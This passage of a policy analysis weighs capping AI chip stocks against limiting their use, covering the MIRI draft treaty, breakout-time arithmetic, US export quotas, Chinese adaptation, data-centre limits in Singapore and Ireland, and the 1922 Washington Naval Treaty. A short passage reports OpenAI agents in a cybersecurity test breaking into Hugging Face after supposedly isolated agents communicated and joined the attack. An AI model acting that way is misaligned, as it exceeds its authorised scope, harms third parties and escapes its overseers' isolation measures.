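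The fairest approach is probably to permit chip replacement, exempt nearly complete buildings, and buy out the rest at a falling rate. Governments could fund the buyouts by taxing the scarcity rent. If the buyouts cost $290 billion and the rent is $90 billion a year, a 50 percent tax would cover them in about six and a half years. Because the cap already fixes the number of chips, a moderate tax would not reduce the supply, but it would weaken large chip owners' main reason to support the cap.

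## Comparing the cost with limits on how chips are used

A limit on use would let owners finish most half-built data centres and sell as much inference as customers wanted. The most detailed proposal of this kind is a draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task.

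### What the MIRI draft forbids and permits

The United States and China would lead the agreement. All but the smallest groups of AI chips would have to be in declared facilities, where inspectors could monitor them, and owners could go on running existing models for customers. The restrictions on training depend on the size of the run:

| Training run | Rule | Approximate chip rent |
|---|---|---|
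| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Up to $7,000 |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve | $7,000 to $700,000 |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Over $700,000 |
| Further training of an older model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned | Over $70,000 |

The rental costs are based on H100s at $2.35 an hour, doing 8-bit arithmetic at half their top speed. At that speed, 16 H100s, the largest group the draft leaves unmonitored, would reach the lower threshold in a week and the upper one in two years.

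The ban covers training runs smaller than some that developers had already completed by 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can predict which run will produce a dangerous model, and because better algorithms get more out of the same computation each year. The 50 to 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025 could stay in service. A technical body could also grant exceptions for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

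Developers could still make new small models. At six operations per parameter for each token, 10²⁴ FLOP is enough to train a 3-billion-parameter phone model on about 55 trillion tokens. The same compute would train a model that uses 32 billion parameters per token, as Kimi K2.6 does, on only about 5 trillion tokens.

### Why the draft lets the chips exist

Scher and colleagues considered banning new chips and destroying the old ones. A country that wanted superintelligence might then need a decade or more to build the infrastructure, which would give others plenty of time to intervene. They decided against a ban because they think inspectors can verify what chips do, and because the world would lose the benefits of models that seem safe. Access to chips would also give countries a reason to join the draft agreement, since members could buy them under supervision while sales to non-members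 would be refused by default. They present allowing supervised chips as a compromise between safety and politics, and admit that it may not be the best one.

They also concede several drawbacks. The agreement would give up useful AI capabilities and the American lead in AI, and it would hurt the industry and financial markets. Inspections could leak secrets, and some of the new powers could help an authoritarian government. They do not estimate any of these harms in dollars.

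### Would customers notice?

On the first day, customers would lose almost nothing, and providers would keep their income. In *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a commentator on Anthropic's talk of a pause called it convenient for a company to have its competitors stop development while it kept earning billions in revenue.

Customers might gain at first, because a training ban would free up most of the chips now used for research. At fourfold growth in demand, customers would be using all of those chips within about ten months. At twofold growth it would take more than six years, and companies would have built data centres they didn't need, so a use limit can strand investment too.

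Inspection itself looks affordable. If the United States had 1,000 declared facilities with ten inspectors each, at $300,000 a year per inspector, inspectors would cost $3 billion a year. For comparison, American nuclear plants have two resident inspectors each. Repeating 1 percent of all declared work to check that operators had described it honestly would cost about $4 billion more, based on 38 million H100e at $10,000 each.

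The larger risk is that inspection won't work well enough. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart found that most of the methods they surveyed needed years of research before they could be used. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the draft, Scher (2025) still called this work early-stage. Chips that reliably report their own activity are probably two to five years away. Until then, inspectors would need permanent physical access, and operators would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not clear. Once customers were using all the chips released from research, every million H100e switched off would deprive them of services worth at least $10 billion a year. Savings would offset little of that loss, because the owners would already have paid for the chips.

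One of the more promising methods is to slow the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group but an outside link that can carry little more than text. These groups could answer customers but could not efficiently exchange the corrections that a large training run needs. Agents complicate this, because providers move the stored results of long conversations between machines. For Kimi K2.6, these can take up 4 gigabytes when the text takes up less than one megabyte. Providers would have to put separate storage inside each group, and agents would probably become more expensive to run. Better methods for training across distant chips could also defeat the limit.

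Confidentiality is a more serious problem under limits on use than under a stock cap. Developers would have to show inspectors the code and data for every training run above 10²² FLOP. Inspectors could not take storage devices or data away, but they could remember what they saw or help someone steal a model. A stolen model would also be worth more than one is today, since nobody could legally train a better one to replace it.

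Approvals would take time. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, let a run go ahead if the agency did not respond within 30 days, though the agency could extend its review without limit. The later draft requires written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors, so either government could block a competitor's $7,000 experiment. Ordinary business customers would rarely need approval, because training Kimi K2.6 on 100 million tokens of a company's documents takes about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, one five-hundredth of the threshold. The delays would mostly affect model developers and universities.

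### Frozen models and forbidden research

The models customers use could be kept up to date but would stop improving much, because the training needed for large gains would be illegal. The limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training would let a developer train Kimi K2.6 on about 500 billion tokens of recent text, enough to cover new events and programming languages. If better models would have added 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, American output after five years would be 0.5 percent lower than without the ban, a loss of more than $150 billion a year. The loss could be several times larger, because this estimate leaves out scientific discoveries that would require better models.

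The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would otherwise undermine the limit on training. The restrictions cover research on more efficient AI chips and on methods that would greatly reduce the computation needed to build general-purpose AI, and the draft's commentary extends them to algorithms for inference. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and hope to keep the ban narrow.

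A ban on this research would make inference more expensive. In the middle scenario, American customers need about 42 million H100e after a year. If the ban cut the efficiency gain from 1.8-fold to 1.5-fold, they would need about 51 million. If it stopped all efficiency gains, they would need 76 million. At $10,000 per H100e, the extra chips would cost between $84 billion and $340 billion a year.

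That range is close to the $11 billion to $350 billion estimated for a freeze on chips. The range for use limits is probably too high, since demand would grow more slowly if models stopped improving, and tuning the software that serves existing models might remain legal. Still, use limits leave the deployment economy alone only if they ban training without restricting research. A ban with research restrictions strong enough to last could cost as much as a stock cap. Supporters of a stock cap can claim this as an advantage only if they are willing to let algorithms keep improving.

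### How fast could a country break out?

The main argument for capping stocks is that it lengthens breakout time, which is the time a state that abandons an agreement needs to complete a prohibited training run with the chips it holds. A use limit works only while a government cooperates with inspectors, and a government that expelled them would still have all its chips.

The calculation is simple:

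breakout time = FLOP needed ÷ (H100e held × speed of one H100 × share of that speed in use)

An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. At 50 percent utilization, 20 million H100-equivalents (H100e), roughly all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, perform about 2 × 10²² operations per second.

| Stock | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million H100e | 51 seconds | 14 hours |
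| 200,000 H100e (1 percent of that) | 84 minutes | 58 days |
| 32,000 H100e | 9 hours | 1 year |
| 16 H100e | 2 years | 2,000 years |

Real runs take longer. A government would first have to take over chips that belong to many companies, move customers off them, and prepare the data and code. The chips are in many buildings with slow connections between them, and some would fail during the run. Each training step also depends on the one before, so adding chips eventually stops shortening the run. If a run needs 100,000 steps and each takes at least five seconds, it will take nearly six days or more, no matter how many chips the country has.

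These difficulties add days or months, but they don't make the stock cap effective, because a state does not need to use all its chips. Colossus 1 alone, with its 300,000 H100e, could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in under an hour and 10²⁷ FLOP in 39 days.

A cap high enough to avoid restricting commercial use leaves far more chips than a prohibited run needs. The American stock is 38 million H100e and might grow to 99 million in a year without a freeze. Freezing it at its current level would, in theory, lengthen the breakout time for 10²⁷ FLOP from 2.8 hours to 7.4 hours, which is still too short for a government that needs weeks to agree on sanctions.

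A cap low enough to prevent the run would end most commercial inference. For 10²⁷ FLOP to take a year, the United States could keep only 32,000 H100e, less than 0.2 percent of the roughly 19 million that now serve its customers. For 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit would be 32 H100e.

Stock caps work better against very large training runs. For a run of 10³⁰ FLOP, the same freeze would lengthen the breakout time from about four months to ten. This is a good reason to want a cap if only runs of this size are dangerous, but the ten months would gradually shrink as training requirements fell.

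Hidden chips are a separate problem that a cap does not make easier to solve. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres down to about 10,000 H100e and may miss smaller ones. A secret site just below that size could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in a little over a day.

Governments can also lengthen breakout time without removing chips. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a country would have to give 12 months' notice before leaving the agreement, and the other members could use that year to make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence. The notice period helps only if the country follows the rules for leaving. For a country that breaks them, four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include switches that disable chips. Slow connections between groups of chips would also help if the connections took months to replace.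 Scher and colleagues point out that chips in a few known buildings are easier for other countries to watch and, if necessary, destroy.

### The case for a cap that breakout leaves standing

A supporter of stock caps can reply that one prohibited run matters less than the total amount of AI development. With fewer chips, a country can train fewer models, try fewer ideas and run fewer agents.

The evidence on experiments is mixed. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 improvements in training methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. Researchers could have developed about half of them with eight H100s. A quarter needed almost no computation, typically because they did the same mathematics more efficiently and could be tested without a full training run.

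Even a severe national cap would leave room for millions of experiments of that size. But Barnett counted only the computation in published papers, which omits failed attempts, and computation per innovation was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that trend continued, a typical innovation in 2028 would use around 1,000 H100s. The United States could then run 38,000 such experiments at once under a freeze at the end of 2026, and 99,000 a year later without one. Researchers would drop their least promising ideas first, so the freeze would slow progress proportionally less than it would reduce the number of experiments.

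The argument is stronger for agents, because every extra agent needs more computing. Three more years of growth at the recent rate of 4.6-fold a year would multiply the world's capacity for agentic inference by 97. Under a freeze without chip replacement, efficiency gains of 1.5-fold to 3-fold a year would multiply that capacity by 3 to 27 over the same period. If agents do the research that leads to superintelligence, a freeze could delay it considerably, though at a high cost to everyone who uses agents for other purposes.

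### When running a model is the danger

The MIRI draft permits inference because Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that running existing models would not obviously do much to advance AI research. They warn that if developers train a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, an agreement will have to control inference as well. They expect inference controls to be harder to verify than a training ban.

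Their judgment is much less convincing at the end of 2026. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, reports in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI now writes most of the code at major AI companies. OpenAI's figures on its researchers' use of agents support the same conclusion.

Large teams of agents can also solve problems that people had not solved, or act in ways that people did not want. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had found a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating, and that about 700 joined the attack. Both cases involved inference,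 so a ban on new training runs would not have stopped the agents once their models existed.

A stock cap would not have stopped them either. Suppose each of 10,000 agents writes 30 tokens per second from inputs of 25,000 tokens, using a model that needs four times as much computing as Kimi K2.6. By Epoch AI's figures, they would need about ten GB200 racks, or 1,800 H100e, which is less than 0.01 percent of the American stock. Even if much longer inputs multiplied the requirement by ten, a national cap could only limit how many such teams worked at once.

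Governments could instead limit what people use inference for. Anthropic has begun a small voluntary version of this. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes a legal speed limit on AI that improves AI. In the meantime, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could lengthen. Parekh notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

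A rule like this costs customers little because it restricts only a lab's own research, but it may achieve little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismisses the 14-day wait as hopelessly inadequate and supposes, optimistically, that superintelligence might be six model generations away. Six 14-day waits would add 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months if every competitor obeyed.

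A rival government could not verify compliance with these limits from power use or network traffic, so someone would have to examine what the chips were computing. If a monitoring model needed 5 percent as much computing as the models it monitored, checking all American customers' use would cost about $10 billion a year. Customers might mind the loss of privacy more than the expense, especially if foreign inspectors could read the conversations the monitor flagged.

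Limiting the computing speed of each cluster, for example to the 10²⁰ FLOP per second (100,000 H100e) in Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023), would be less intrusive. About half of OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e served customers in 2025, so OpenAI would have had to divide those chips among at least nine clusters. Customers might hardly notice, because independent conversations can easily run on different clusters. But a single cluster within the limit would still be enough for more than 50 teams the size of the one that solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

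Exempting inference chips from a stock cap becomes much riskier if agreements must limit inference too. Owners could run as many research agents as they wanted on the exempt chips, unless inspectors could confirm that the work was for customers. If inspectors can't confirm this, governments will have to either accept the research agents or cap the chips that everyone uses.

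## What happened where computing capacity was capped

No countries have yet agreed to a joint cap on their AI chips, but governments have capped other countries' chips and their own data centres. In January 2025 the United States set import quotas for most of the world, then dropped them four months later. It has restricted China's supply of AI chips since 2022. Singapore and Ireland limited new data centres because they were worried about electricity.

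### Fifty thousand chips per country

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Framework in its last week in office. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy as many AI chips as they liked. China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo could buy no advanced chips. Everyone else got a quota. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that this group included India, Israel and Switzerland as well as Yemen. According to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025), the restrictions also covered 17 of the EU's 27 members.

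The Commerce Department measured the quota in total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Each country could import 790 million TPP:

790,000,000 ÷ (1,979 × 8) = about 49,900 H100s

A country's quota of chips had to last from 2025 to 2027, so a country that bought them all in the first year would have to wait until 2028 for more. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that officials would normally approve orders within the quota and refuse any beyond it. The quota limited new imports and didn't count chips that a country already had, or weaker models such as the H20, as Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen (2025) point out in *Silent Saboteurs*.

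Every country had the same cap, whatever its size, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff stresses in *The Parting Blow*. The cap allowed India about 34 H100s per million people and Estonia about 36,000 per million.

CSIS objects that the quota would allow fewer chips as they improved, only about 13,200 of Nvidia's GB300s and perhaps 6,400 of the chips on sale in 2027. This objection is weak, because each newer chip does more work. On Li's index, 13,200 GB300s provide as much agentic inference as 330,000 H100s, so a country that waited for them would have got more than six times as much inference from its quota as from 50,000 H100s. But the quota did shrink relative to the world's supply. Fifty thousand H100s were 0.25 percent of all the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025, and will be less than 0.1 percent of the likely total a year later.

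The quota was also too high to keep these countries at least a generation behind the frontier, which CSIS says was the aim. The rule set the frontier at training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. A cluster of 50,000 H100s running at half its top speed would complete such a run in 23 days. The chips would normally have had many owners, but a determined government could have bought them all.

### Ways past the quota

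The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists several ways for a country to get more chips. CSIS also gives the yearly limits for approved national companies.

| Route | Who could use it | H100s allowed in one country |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licences | Any buyer | 50,000, shared by the whole country |
| Deal between governments | Countries that aligned their export controls and technology security with the United States | 100,000, shared by the whole country |
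| Small orders | Any buyer | About 1,700 per order |
| Approved national company | Companies from any country not under an arms embargo | 100,000 by the end of 2025, rising to 320,000 by the end of 2027 |
| Approved global company | Companies from the United States and the 18 allies | 7 percent of the company's worldwide capacity |

Only the first two routes counted against the national quota. *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, confirms that approved companies had separate allowances. Thirty small orders would have brought in another 51,000 H100s without counting against the quota.

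The last route was by far the largest. Five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or about 14 million H100e. If each had put 7 percent of its chips in the same capped country, that country would have hosted about a million H100e, twenty times its quota. Approved companies also had to keep at least 75 percent of their chips in the United States and allied countries, so the five could have placed at most 3.6 million H100e across all capped countries.

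The framework therefore limited who could own the chips in a country more than how many it could host. CSIS cites a projection that Malaysia's data centres would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 megawatts in 2027, with nearly half of the 2027 capacity suited to Nvidia's most advanced chips. Fifty thousand H100s and their supporting equipment use about 73 megawatts, or 4 percent of that half. Malaysian owners could apply for approval, but four American government departments had to agree, and loan payments would fall due while the owners waited. CSIS expected most owners to rent their buildings to American cloud companies instead. Much of the profit from Malaysia's data centres would then have gone abroad.

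The limits could hurt American companies too. Oracle planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which would probably have taken it over the 7 percent limit. CSIS expected some of the displaced construction to move to Australia, which had no quota and already had about 3 gigawatts planned.

### Complaints, then withdrawal

European governments objected mainly to unequal treatment. Two members of the European Commission called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk" in *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*. Members of the European Parliament complained that the rule divided the EU's single market. The Polish research institute PISM warned in *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* that the limits could set back Poland's digital strategy and discourage foreign companies from building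 data centres there.

A quota of 50,000 H100s was probably more than Estonia or Latvia would have used by 2027, but they were offended to be ranked below Germany and France despite being close American allies. An agreed cap that applied one rule to everyone might avoid this complaint, even if it were tighter.

Companies objected to the lost sales and the paperwork. An Nvidia executive called the rule "sweeping overreach", according to Fortune's *Nvidia lashes out at Biden administration sweeping last minute export controls* (2025). In a statement, Nvidia argued that mainstream AI had become part of every new application, and that governments had been wise not to dictate how companies sold ordinary computers.

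The most detailed complaint was *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, by the Oracle executive Glueck (2025). He argued that most AI chips abroad ran ordinary features of business software, such as fraud detection and customer records. The government, he said, should have regulated only the few data centres large enough to train frontier models, which is an argument for a use limit. He also claimed that the rule would shrink the world chip market for American companies by 80 percent. That can't be right, because the United States alone had bought 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022, and neither it nor the 18 allies faced a quota.

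Glueck also asked whether replacing old chips would count against the quota. It apparently would have, because officials planned to count exports. A country with 50,000 H100e that replaced a fifth of them each year would have used 30,000 of its three-year quota just to keep its stock constant.

The Trump administration dropped the rule on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, though CSIS had thought the administration would more likely than not keep and expand it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cites harm to American innovation, burdens on companies, and damage to relations with dozens of countries that the rule had demoted to the second tier. The law firm Steptoe notes in *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025) that the rule would also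 have introduced the first export controls on the parameters of AI models.

Officials then drafted a replacement. According to a Bloomberg report cited by TrendForce, a market research firm, the draft would have given orders of up to 1,000 GB300s a fairly simple review. For a company to get more than 200,000 in one country, the host government would have had to take part in the approval, make security commitments and invest in American AI infrastructure. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft in March 2026 without explanation, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

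The United States never enforced the 2025 quotas, so they provide no data on what such quotas cost. They are better evidence of whether countries will accept quotas, though only quotas that another country imposes. The capped countries had no say in their quotas, and the United States accepted no limit on its own chips in return.

### A Chinese quota tied to American sales

China has faced real limits for much longer. The United States began restricting China's purchases of advanced chips in October 2022, and Nvidia responded with slower chips such as the H20. Until 2026, the limits applied to the quality of chips rather than their number.

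That changed in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lets companies apply to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, where officials had previously refused almost every request. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but reads memory about 40 percent faster, which makes it better for inference. For each model of chip, total shipments to China can be no more than half of what the seller ships to American customers:

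maximum shipments to China = 0.5 × shipments to American customers

If Americans had bought a million H200s, China could buy 500,000, about a tenth of the 5 million H100e it has now. The formula doesn't require a forecast of demand, and it guarantees that the United States stays ahead in each model. But the quota depends on American demand, and American buyers are abandoning the H200 for newer chips. The quota would stop growing when they stopped buying it, and a chip designed only for China would have a quota of zero.

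Sellers must also certify that exports won't delay any American order or take factory capacity away from chips for Americans. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of each shipment. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) describes a 25 percent duty that President Trump imposed on imports of similar chips the day before the rule took effect. Companies package nearly all these chips in Taiwan, so a chip bound for China would have to enter the United States for testing and would probably incur the duty.

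According to press reports in early 2026, American officials also considered limiting each Chinese customer to 75,000 H200s. That many chips would have a quarter of the computing power of Colossus 1 and could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about 16 days. A limit per customer would have spread the chips among more companies without capping the national total.

The Chinese government was less eager for the chips than American officials had expected. On the day the rule appeared, Roy (2026) noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had said China was "rejecting" the H200. In late February Nvidia told investors it had not yet earned revenue from H200 sales to China and didn't know whether the Chinese government would allow imports.

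Chinese companies wanted more chips but left quota unused because their government wanted them to buy from Huawei and other domestic suppliers. An unused quota usually means that a cap is too high to restrict anyone, so a regulator who looked only at the unused quota would have badly underestimated demand. The episode also suggests that a government may accept a costly shortage if it believes the shortage will make the country more independent.

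### How Chinese AI services coped

The shortage did not make Chinese AI expensive. Goujon and colleagues compare DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, with OpenAI's o1, a model of similar ability. R1 cost $2.19 per million output tokens and o1 cost $60. Subsidies explain little of the gap, because Nebius, a cloud company outside China, could offer R1 for $2.40. OpenAI's high margin explains part of it, and R1's efficient design explains much of the rest. DeepSeek had said that American chip controls were a serious obstacle, so it had a strong reason to economise on computing.

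Chinese AI companies responded to the shortage by rationing access to their services. In February 2025 DeepSeek stopped taking new payments from software developers for almost three weeks because it was short of servers. It then cut its prices by up to 75 percent at night, which moved some requests to hours when chips were idle. In January 2026 Zhipu restricted daily sales of its coding subscription, and the following month it raised the price by about 30 percent.

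The large cloud companies kept growing, but more slowly than they could have. Tencent told investors in November 2025 that it had spent less than planned because it couldn't get enough chips, and that its cloud revenue would otherwise have grown faster. Alibaba's cloud revenue rose 34 percent that autumn, although the company said it could not install servers as fast as customers ordered capacity.

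The shortage may also have delayed at least one new model. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had postponed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, and had gone back to Nvidia's for training while using Huawei's for inference.

It is hard to say how much of this the export limits caused, because American companies also rationed their services in 2026, even though they faced no limit on how many chips they could buy. The best open models, most of them Chinese, were still only about four months behind the best closed ones on average.

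Chinese companies adapted in several ways besides building more efficient models. Publishing a model's parameters, as DeepSeek did, lets foreign companies serve foreign customers on chips that no Chinese limit covers. Huawei increased production. Goujon and colleagues cite a report that the share of usable chips on its AI production line rose from 20 to 40 percent in a year, which doubles the line's output. Huawei also stockpiled high-speed memory after the press reported American plans to restrict its export. The restrictions took effect about six months after those reports, in December 2024.

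Companies could also get around the cap by renting chips abroad. CSIS reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was on course to lease 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027. If used entirely for AI chips, that capacity could support about 430,000 H100s, or newer chips with the computing power of 760,000 H100s. That is roughly 9 to 15 percent of the AI computing power inside China.

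### Closing the rental route

In November 2026 the United States acted to limit these rentals. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides a "significant" amount of computing to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. Data centres already above it have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

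The threshold allows a lot of inference. If the corrected estimate for Kimi K2.6 on GB200 racks is right, 760 H100e at full capacity could generate more than 100 million short chatbot answers a day, though agents would use up that capacity much faster. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that share their work, so a Chinese company could apparently rent a little under 760 H100e in each of many separate places. It could use these scattered chips to serve customers but not to train a frontier model. In this respect the rule is more like Aguirre's speed limit on clusters than a stock cap.

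The rule also exempts recommender systems such as TikTok's, because the government does not consider them a threat to national security. This is a small working example of an exemption for commercial inference. A customer could use the same chip to recommend videos in the evening and run a coding agent overnight, and the rule does not place inspectors in data centres to check. The exemption will therefore depend on what exporters and data-centre owners know about their customers.

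China's experience is mixed evidence on what an agreed cap would cost. China has about 3.5 H100 equivalents for every thousand people, compared with about 110 in the United States, yet Chinese companies run popular chatbots and build models close to the frontier. A freeze at today's American level would leave Americans with far more computing capacity per person than China has had. But Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad, let foreign companies run their models, and learn from research done on much larger American clusters. A worldwide cap would rule out renting extra chips abroad and restrict the other two options, so each missing chip could cost more than it has cost China.

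### Singapore and Ireland limit their own data centres

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019. CSIS cites projections that data centres could use 12 percent of the country's electricity by 2030, and Singapore has little land and few sources of renewable energy. The government began accepting applications again in 2022, but only for efficient designs. In 2023 it chose four projects with a combined 80 megawatts, enough for about 55,000 H100s. In 2024 it promised at least another 300 megawatts, with priority for projects that use green energy.

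Much of the building that Singapore turned away went to Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait, where land and power are cheaper. But the pause explains only part of Malaysia's data centre growth, most of which came after the pause had ended, when demand for AI was rising everywhere. Companies in Singapore could still use data centres an hour's drive away with almost no delay in the connection, which kept the cost to customers low. Vacancies in Singapore were scarce, so owners of existing data centres there saw their rents rise to among the highest in the world, much as owners of existing chips would collect scarcity rent under a cap.

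Pressure on the electricity supply also led to the limits around Dublin. Data centres used 14 percent of Ireland's metered electricity in 2021, according to the country's statistics office. That November the energy regulator told grid operators to consider where each new data centre would be, whether it could generate its own power, and whether it could cut its use when electricity was short. The national grid operator then said it did not expect to connect any new data centres in the Dublin area until 2028.

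Data centres nevertheless increased their electricity use by about 75 percent over the next three years, to 22 percent of the Irish total in 2024. Companies that already had grid contracts kept adding servers until they used all the power they had reserved. A chip treaty that exempted signed contracts could fail in the same way on a much larger scale. Some Irish developers looked for sites outside Dublin or planned to generate power from gas, and others built elsewhere in Europe. Ireland still had more than a gigawatt of planned AI capacity in early 2025, according to CSIS. In December 2025 the regulator replaced the old policy with one that lets new data centres connect if they supply generation or storage to match their demand and meet most of their needs from renewable sources.

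Both governments relaxed their limits after finding conditions that eased the original problem. Electricity supply is easy to measure, so a government can tell when it has enough, but supporters of a chip cap would find it much harder to show that AI had become safe enough to lift the cap. Both limits also began before the surge in demand for inference, when most data centres stored files and ran ordinary software, so they provide little evidence of what a shortage of AI chips would cost.

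Similar pauses have since gained support in the United States. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new AI data centres in December 2025, and legislators in several states proposed their own in early 2026. Many local opponents worry about electricity bills, water and noise. They could ally with people who want a cap for safety reasons, but their support might not last. When a county blocks a data centre, its residents keep all their AI services because the servers are installed elsewhere. Under an international cap, the servers couldn't be installed elsewhere, and the same residents would face higher prices or tighter usage limits.

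## Past treaties that froze stocks or production at a cost

Governments have agreed before to stop adding to a stock of expensive equipment, or to stop making a profitable product. Four well-documented cases are the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the American-Soviet freeze on nuclear missile launchers of 1972, the moratorium on commercial whaling of 1982 and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals of 1987. None limited anything with as large and fast-growing a civilian market as AI chips. But the negotiators faced some of the problems that a cap on chips would raise, such as which unit to count and what to do with half-finished projects.

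### Battleships by the ton

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships and battlecruisers, which the naval treaty called capital ships. In February 1922 they agreed with France and Italy to cap the total tonnage each navy could hold. The text in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) gives these figures:

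| Country | Cap on capital ships (tons) | Capital ships kept in 1922 (tons) | Cap on aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 500,650 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 580,450 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 301,320 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | about 217,700 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | about 179,900 | 60,000 |

The British, French and Italian fleets started above their caps and would shrink as old ships retired. A navy could normally replace a ship only after 20 years, and apart from a few named exceptions, nobody could start building a new one until November 1931.

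The most painful losses were ships already under construction. The United States had 15, on which it had spent more than $330 million. It finished two, converted two into aircraft carriers and disposed of 11. One of the 11, the *Washington*, was about three-quarters complete when work stopped, and the Navy sank it as a target in 1924. Admiralty Trilogy's slide deck *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922* puts the total tonnage to be scrapped at over 1.6 million, nearly as much as the 1.7 million tons that the five caps allowed. The scrapping figure probably includes ships the yards had barely begun.

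One exemption led to others. The Americans wanted Japan to scrap the *Mutsu*, which they considered unfinished, but Japan insisted that the ship was complete and kept it. To restore the balance, the United States finished two more ships and Britain got permission to build two new ones, though both had to retire older ships in exchange. If a chip treaty let one country finish a nearly complete data centre, its rivals would probably ask for similar exemptions.

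The savings were large enough to make these losses tolerable. US Navy spending fell from about $650 million in 1921 to about $330 million in 1923. Part of that drop was postwar demobilization, but one year at the lower level saved almost as much as the country had spent on the unfinished ships. Japan was spending about a third of its national budget on its navy. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Japanese moderates accepted limits because an arms race would have been a heavy burden on the economy. The head of the Japanese delegation, Katō Tomosaburō, also saw that a smaller American fleet would be less of a threat. Taxpayers had already paid for the scrapped ships, and the continuing losses fell on shipyards and steelworks. Britain, for example, ordered four battlecruisers in October 1921 and cancelled them within months.

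A battleship's usefulness depends mainly on how it compares with the enemy's battleships. If two rivals each give up half their fleets, neither is much less safe, and both save money. The same is partly true of the AI chips that labs use to race each other, but not of chips that serve customers, because a hospital that loses an AI service is no better off when a foreign hospital loses one too.

The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but not how many a navy could have, so the competition shifted to cruisers. Navies designed new ones up to the limit, and Naval Gazing (2018) identifies the *Pensacola* as the first American example. The United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva in 1927 to limit cruiser fleets but failed to agree, and France and Italy did not attend. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* capped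 cruisers in 1930, eight years after battleships, and extended the halt in battleship building to the end of 1936.

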